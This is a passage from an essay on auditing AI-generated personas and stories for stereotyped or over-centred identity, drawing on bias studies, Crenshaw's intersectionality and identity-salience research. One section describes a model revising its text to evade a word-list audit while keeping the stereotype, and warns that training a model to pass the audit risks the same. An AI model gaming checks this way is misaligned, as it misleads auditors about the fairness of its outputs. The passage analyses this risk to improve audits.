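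The example also assumes that every prompt fails equally often. Suppose instead that 25 of the 100 prompts, perhaps those about Black women, fail 90% of the time and the other 75 fail 10% of the time. The first batch still has 30 faulty texts, but about 24 remain after regeneration instead of 15. An auditor should therefore count failures for each group and rewrite the prompts that keep failing.

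Revision can work better than starting again if the checker is good. The results of Anantaprayoon and colleagues give a rough idea of the range, although their multiple-choice rates are unlikely to carry over exactly. If GPT-3.5 checked its own texts at those rates, one round of revision would leave about 26 of the 30 faulty texts. If Llama 3 checked GPT-3.5's texts instead, it would leave about six, assuming the revisions spoiled none of the good texts.

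A developer could also keep regenerating until every text passes. In the original example, each attempt has a 6% chance of being faulty but passing, and a 63% chance of being good and passing. About 9% of the accepted texts (6/69) would then be faulty, and the developer would have to generate roughly 145 texts to get 100 that pass. Because all 100 passed the audit, its verdicts would show no faults, so the developer would need a different measure to detect the roughly nine faulty texts among them.

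### What the finished text leaves out

An output check cannot detect an identity marker that influenced the model's work but does not appear in the text. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* provides some evidence by comparing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's final answer to a programming problem with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The prompts described the user as, for example, a Brazilian woman with one year of experience.

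Gemini referred to nationality in 30.2% of its reasoning and 8.6% of its final answers, which is the 21.6-point drop noted earlier. Since 34.2% of outputs mentioned nationality in at least one of the two, about a quarter of all outputs mentioned it only in the reasoning.

Other markers were more common in the answers. Greetings such as "Olá" and "Namaste" rose from 19.2% of the reasoning to 65.4% of the answers, and passages in the user's supposed native language rose from 9.9% to 32.5%. An auditor who searched the answers for the word "Brazilian" would therefore conclude that nationality hardly mattered, even when the model greeted users in Portuguese.

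Answers to non-binary users contained the fewest markers, averaging 0.89, compared with nearly 1.8 for men and for women. Non-binary users were also the only group for whom markers were rarer in the answers than in the reasoning. Yet the only description that significantly lowered Gemini's accuracy was of a non-binary Indian developer with one year of experience. Gemini solved 64.0% of the problems with that description, compared with 67.6% when the prompt described nobody. One result out of 18 is too little to establish a connection, but few markers in a text need not mean equal treatment.

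These percentages are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers tried five ways of describing the user and chose the one that produced the most markers. The effect on quality is uncertain, because the second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved more problems when the prompt described a user.

Where developers have access to a model's reasoning, reading it as well as the answer would improve an audit. But written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches an answer, so race may have affected the answer even if the reasoning never mentions it.

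Stereotypes can also appear when the same model does a different task. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how readily people link a group with, for example, good or bad words, and researchers have adapted it for language models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found biased associations in all ten models tested, most strongly for race and socioeconomic status. Models with stronger associations also made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the associations, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) found that reasoning helped in some cases.

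Those medical choices are outputs too, so an auditor who looked at them could find the problem. The risk is in auditing one kind of output and trusting another. A company might check the life stories of 1,000 simulated patients, find them varied and fair, and then use the same model to decide which patients get an appointment. The company would have learned very little about those decisions by checking the life stories.

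### Avoiding the words and keeping the trope

An audit can also fail because people or models adapt to it. If a developer rejects every text that contains "resilience", prompt writers will learn to ban the word, and a model revising its work will replace it with a phrase like "never let it break her", which keeps the stereotype. Training a model to pass the audit would carry the same risk on a larger scale.

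Word lists detect stereotypes poorly even when nobody is trying to evade them. Wan and Chang give the example of two texts, one about a male athlete who has run marathons and pushes himself to the limit, and one about a female athlete who loves sharing her passion for dance with students. Word matching found no agentic or communal words in either. On their labelled sentences, it was right 46.65% of the time, compared with 91.69% for the classifier they trained. The second figure may overstate the classifier's accuracy, since GPT-3.5 had written those sentences to be agentic or communal and the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones.

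An auditor can make evasion harder by recalculating the marked words for each batch, since a newly overused word such as "unbreakable" will then show up. This fails if the replacements are varied enough. In the earlier example, "heritage" appeared 30 times in one batch and ten times in the other, for a score of 2.90. If the model spreads the same idea over ten words, each used three times in the first batch and once in the second, each word scores only about 0.9 (with the prior divided equally among them), so none would count as marked, although the idea is as common as before.

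A classifier or a reader can still detect the pattern. In the study by Ghosal and colleagues, for example, LGBTQ+ readers recognised many queer texts without the identity terms. Keeping one measure out of the revision process also helps, because neither the model nor the prompt writer can then adjust to it.

Human readers can check a random sample instead of reading every text. If 9% of the texts in a large accepted batch are still over-centred, a reader who can recognise the fault has about a 15% chance of finding none in a sample of 20, but less than a 1% chance in a sample of 50.

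## When does identity belong at the centre?

Adding hobbies to a prompt and auditing the finished texts should both make identity less prominent, which is the wrong change for some people and some tasks. A woman who has spent twenty years fighting housing segregation might find a portrait full of her hobbies as false as one full of gospel music. Developers who routinely apply both remedies could leave out what matters most to her while believing they were being fair.

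### The case against leaving identity out

This objection draws on a long-standing criticism of colour-blindness, the view that fairness means disregarding people's race. In *Racism without Racists* (2003), the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva argues that colour-blindness lets people put racial inequality down to individual choices, the market or culture, as though race had nothing to do with it. Editing a text can have the same effect. Suppose a bank turned down a woman's mortgage application because of her race. If an auditor cuts the references to race from her story, readers may well assume she was bad with money.

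In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the paper that introduced the term "intersectionality", the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) showed how American courts overlooked Black women by considering race and sex separately. In one case, five Black women sued General Motors over its policy of laying off the newest workers first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The court allowed a claim about race or a claim about sex, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired women before 1964, all of them white. It then dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another lawsuit.

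An auditor who treats race and gender as separate markers and trims whichever takes up more space could make the same mistake. If a biography of one of these workers mentioned only her race or only her sex, it could not explain why she lost her job.

In another case, against Hughes Helicopters, the court doubted that a Black woman could represent all the company's female employees, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. Crenshaw replied that a claim is not more inclusive just because it doesn't mention race. White women can leave race out because theirs does not add to their disadvantage. Similarly, a persona with no stated race may look universal but describe a white person's life.

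Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an accident can involve cars from one direction or from several. Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, often both together, and sometimes a kind that is more than the sum of the two. Her argument is therefore a reason to look at each case before deciding how prominent identity should be, and it does not support a rule that identity must always be prominent.

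This objection need not defeat the proposal, which keeps the demographic facts in the prompt and has auditors check only whether a text centres one of them disproportionately. The mortgage story should pass, since race is the reason for what happened. An auditor who rejects every text with more than, say, three sentences about race would wrongly reject it. The objection therefore rules out a fixed limit of that kind, though auditors could still use one that depends on the task.

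### The pressure to be typical

Constant attention to identity also has drawbacks. Erica Baker Joy, a Black engineer who used to work at Google, wrote in 2014 about colleagues who expected her to fit a stereotype and were disappointed when she wasn't a "sassy black woman".

Kirby and Kaiser (2020), in *Person-Message Fit*, studied this pressure in five experiments with 1,316 African Americans. Participants read a consulting firm's recruitment brochure and imagined applying for a job there. One version described employees' racial and cultural differences as an asset, and a colour-blind version described them as unimportant. Most of the experiments included a third version that did not mention the subject. Participants thought the company in that version paid no more attention to group differences than the colour-blind company did.

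In the first experiment, participants expected more pressure to act like a typical member of their group at the company that celebrated differences (3.93 on a seven-point scale) than at the other two companies (3.13 each). How they felt at the company depended on how central being Black was to their identity. When Kirby and Kaiser pooled their results, people for whom it was central felt less anxious and more authentic at the company that celebrated differences than at either of the others. People for whom it was not central felt more anxious and less authentic there than at the colour-blind company. One of the four experiments that measured these feelings did not show this pattern.

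In the last experiment, participants also described their interests and personality for the company, much as a persona prompt asks a model to do. Among people who identified weakly with their race, those writing for the company that celebrated differences came across as less authentic, and readers were less keen to hire them. Kirby and Kaiser had also expected that the pressure would make these people describe themselves in more stereotyped terms, but they found no such effect overall.

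Although these were reactions to a company's message rather than a generated portrait, they suggest that a paragraph about heritage could please one Black reader and make another feel reduced to a category. A prompt that specifies only "a Black woman" leaves open which of these two people the model should portray. The prompt's writer could add how important being Black is to the woman, which is itself an individuating detail.

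### How often people mention identity themselves

In a study published in 1978, the psychologist William McGuire and his colleagues gave children at mostly white American schools the prompt "Tell us about yourself." Only 1% of the white children mentioned their ethnicity, compared with 17% of the Black children and 14% of the Hispanic children.

McGuire explained the difference with distinctiveness theory, which holds that people notice in themselves whatever sets them apart from those around them. In a class of dark-haired children, the only redhead is the most likely to mention hair. The psychologist Beverly Daniel Tatum gives a similar example in *Identity Development in Adolescence*. At seven, her son David would have described himself as smart, fond of computer games and tall for his age, but probably not as Black.

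Real people therefore don't mention their identity at equal rates across groups. Suppose an auditor has 100 personas of Black pupils and 100 of white pupils at a school like these, and ethnicity comes up in 17 of the first batch and one of the second. A statistical test for equal rates would show a clear bias (p < 0.001), even though the personas match the real children exactly. Lowering the rate for Black personas to the white rate would remove ethnicity from 16 of the 17 that mention it.

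McGuire's result also weakens Ghosal and colleagues' argument that a neutral question should draw a similar spread of topics from everyone, at least when the question is about oneself. But 83% of the Black children did not mention ethnicity, so a batch of outputs in which nearly every Black pupil mentions it would still be over-centred.

Much of the later research uses the Twenty Statements Test, in which people write twenty answers to the question "Who am I?" In the version used in *Self-Identity Development among Indigenous Adolescents from the Far North of Russia*, they have 12 minutes, and the researchers sort the answers into categories such as family, ethnicity, future occupation and interests. People usually start with the social groups they belong to, then describe their looks, character and preferences, according to *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self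 through Introspective Computation*. A persona that opens with "I'm a Black woman" and then talks about radios would fit this order.

Steck, Heckert and Heckert (2003), in *The salience of racial identity among African-American and white students*, gave the test to students at three mostly white universities and one historically Black university. Distinctiveness explained only part of the results. Black students were more likely to mention race at the mostly white universities, as expected, but white students were no more likely to mention it where they were in the minority. A third of the Black students at the historically Black university listed race, even though they were in the majority.

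So being outnumbered matters, but it cannot be the only cause. Tatum argues that young Black people think about themselves in terms of race because other people see them that way, and enrolling at a Black university doesn't remove all of those people from a student's life. White students who choose such a university may also be unusual in ways that affect their answers.

HERI's *New Research Examines Racial Identity Salience among College Students* reports on a survey of 4,981 students at 14 American colleges. Students from groups that were often targets of bias or badly underrepresented on campus spent more time thinking about race than their white peers, but students varied widely within every group. In *Social identity*, Garza and Herringer (1987) found that the identities that came most readily to American undergraduates included hobbies and athletics as well as gender, religion and ethnicity.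 Asian and Hispanic students rated their ethnic and gender identities as more important than "mainstream Americans" did.

An auditor who uses such research as a baseline should distinguish how many people mention race from how much they write about it. If a third of students list race once among their twenty answers, race makes up one in 60 answers. A set of personas in which a third mention race but devote half their text to it would match the students in how many mention race, but would give race a much larger share of the text.

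The question also affects whether people mention their identity. Asking "Who am I?" twenty times invites people to name categories, which "Describe your average day" does not. An auditor therefore needs a baseline from the same group answering the same question, preferably in similar surroundings. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected self-descriptions that seldom referred to race, but these are a baseline for their six questions and may not suit other questions.

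### What happens when the prompt leaves identity out

If a developer drops identity from the prompt to avoid over-centring, the model has to choose the characters' identities itself. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues examined those choices in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, using 500,000 very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in their relationships. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) each wrote 1,000 stories per prompt for 100 prompts. None of the prompts mentioned race, gender or sexuality, and half set up an unequal relationship, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one.

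The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and race from names. They split each character across racial groups in proportion to the real people with that name, so a Maria counts as 72.3% Latina. To measure omission, they divided each group's share of the characters by its share in the US census. When the prompt contained no unequal relationship, white characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and the setting. Across the three settings, the median ratio was 1.25 to 1.34 for white people and 0.22 to 0.66 for the minority groups.

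Minority characters became more common when a story included someone who needed help. Across the five models, Maria was the star student in 364 stories and the struggling one in 13,580. Sarah was the star in 10,925 and the struggling student in 5,939. In one story by Claude 2.0, John excels in Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has recently arrived from Mexico and struggles to read and write her own language.

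Shieh and colleagues also report much larger ratios, including one of 1,309 for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. That figure reflects the rarity of Latino star students more than the number of struggling ones. The model wrote only 15,000 stories with a star student and a struggling one, so at most about 11 of the star students could have been Latino boys.

The few characters with a stated minority identity had a narrow range of roles. Inuit people appeared 13 times in unequal stories, 12 of them as sick patients. When Native American characters had the more powerful role, 18 out of 19 taught someone a traditional hobby such as making dreamcatchers. Openly gay and transgender characters were most often homeless because they had come out. Leaving identity out of the prompt thus produced a mostly white cast and did not prevent over-centring in the stories where a minority identity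 appeared.

The researchers collected these stories between August and November 2023 and published a first version of the study, *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), the following April. All five models are now old, and newer ones behave differently, though not always better.

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six more recent models continue 23,800 stories about a talking animal of unstated gender. The models used masculine pronouns in 40.6% of the stories and feminine ones in 2.2%. In the rest, they mostly called the animal "it" or repeated its name. When 1,327 people continued a nearly identical story, 39.9% made the animal masculine and 13.4% made it feminine. The models were more neutral than people, but almost entirely because they made the animal female less often. The participants were readers of a data-journalism site, so they may not be typical, and their stories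 used only one of the models' four settings.

Newer models sometimes generate mostly women. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six current models 30 times for a chief executive in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on the comparison, since women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of the population.

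Zheng and colleagues argue that the demographic benchmark should depend on the text's purpose. For general fiction, they prefer population shares, because a story about an invented executive need not reproduce the effects of past discrimination in hiring. For a simulation of the workforce, occupational figures make sense. When they scored the same texts on race, religion and sexual orientation using equal shares for every category instead of population shares, the scores for individual combinations of place, role and format changed substantially, by an average of 0.28 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model.

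An auditor looking for over-centring likewise has to decide what the text is for before deciding which real people's accounts to compare it with.

### Asking members of the group

In participatory validation, members of the group portrayed judge the outputs. The LGBTQ+ readers in the study by Ghosal and colleagues tested only whether an identity was recognisable. A validation panel would also need to consider whether an output gives identity too much or too little weight for the task.

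In a 2023 study by Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues, 56 disabled people in 19 focus groups questioned a chatbot about disability and discussed its answers. They rarely found the answers openly offensive, but they recognised subtler stereotypes from their own lives and the media, such as disabled people who exist to inspire others and able-bodied people who come to their rescue.

Members of a group do not always agree, however, on how they should be represented. When Kelly Avery Mack and colleagues showed AI-generated images to 25 disabled people in 2024, participants objected to repeated stock figures, such as the person in a wheelchair, but differed over what good representation would involve. One of their suggestions was that the system return several varied images for each prompt, which is a sensible response to disagreement because no single image then has to represent everybody.

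The experiments by Kirby and Kaiser suggest one way a panel might divide. Suppose seven of 12 Black readers think a persona gives race the right weight and five think it gives race too much. A majority vote would pass the text and hide the split. If the auditor also asks how central being Black is to each reader, the five may turn out to be mostly people for whom it matters less. The persona could then be a fair portrait of some Black women and a poor one of others, and the auditor should check whether the batch represents both groups.

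Panels also place a burden on their members. Shieh and colleagues kept the reading and labelling of their stories within the research team because of the biases they had found. Asking Latina readers to assess thousands of stories about a struggling Maria would expose them to the portrayals the audit is supposed to prevent. A small sample, fair pay and the freedom to stop would reduce this burden.

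### One woman in two texts

The 34-year-old Black woman who repairs old radios, shares a flat with her brother and is saving for a workshop could appear in research for a banking app. The designers want to know how she manages her money:

"I get paid when a radio goes back to its owner, so some months are thin. My brother sends me his half of the rent, usually late. I'd like the app to show me what I can spend without touching the workshop money."

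This text doesn't mention her race, and that is about right. Her race can stay in the profile so the designers can check whom their personas include. If 3% of real Black women brought up race when asked the same question, a batch of 100 personas in which 40 did so would be over-centred. Race would matter more if the app used a camera to identify customers. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial programs for guessing gender from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A persona for testing that feature should mention her skin colour.

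The same woman could also appear in training material for a study of discrimination, where interviewers practise asking people about their experiences:

"On the phone, the agent was keen to let me the shop. When I turned up, he looked past me and asked if my husband would be doing the repairs. Then he told me it had gone. A white man I know from the radio club rang the next day, and the agent offered him a viewing."

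Here race and gender belong at the centre, and every sentence helps to show what part they played in her losing the shop. The text still mentions the radios and the workshop, but they now explain what she was trying to do when the agent turned her away. She cannot tell whether he objected to her race, her sex or the combination, and an editor should not decide for her by cutting one of them. If both were cut, an interviewer would be practising on a woman who was too late to rent a shop.
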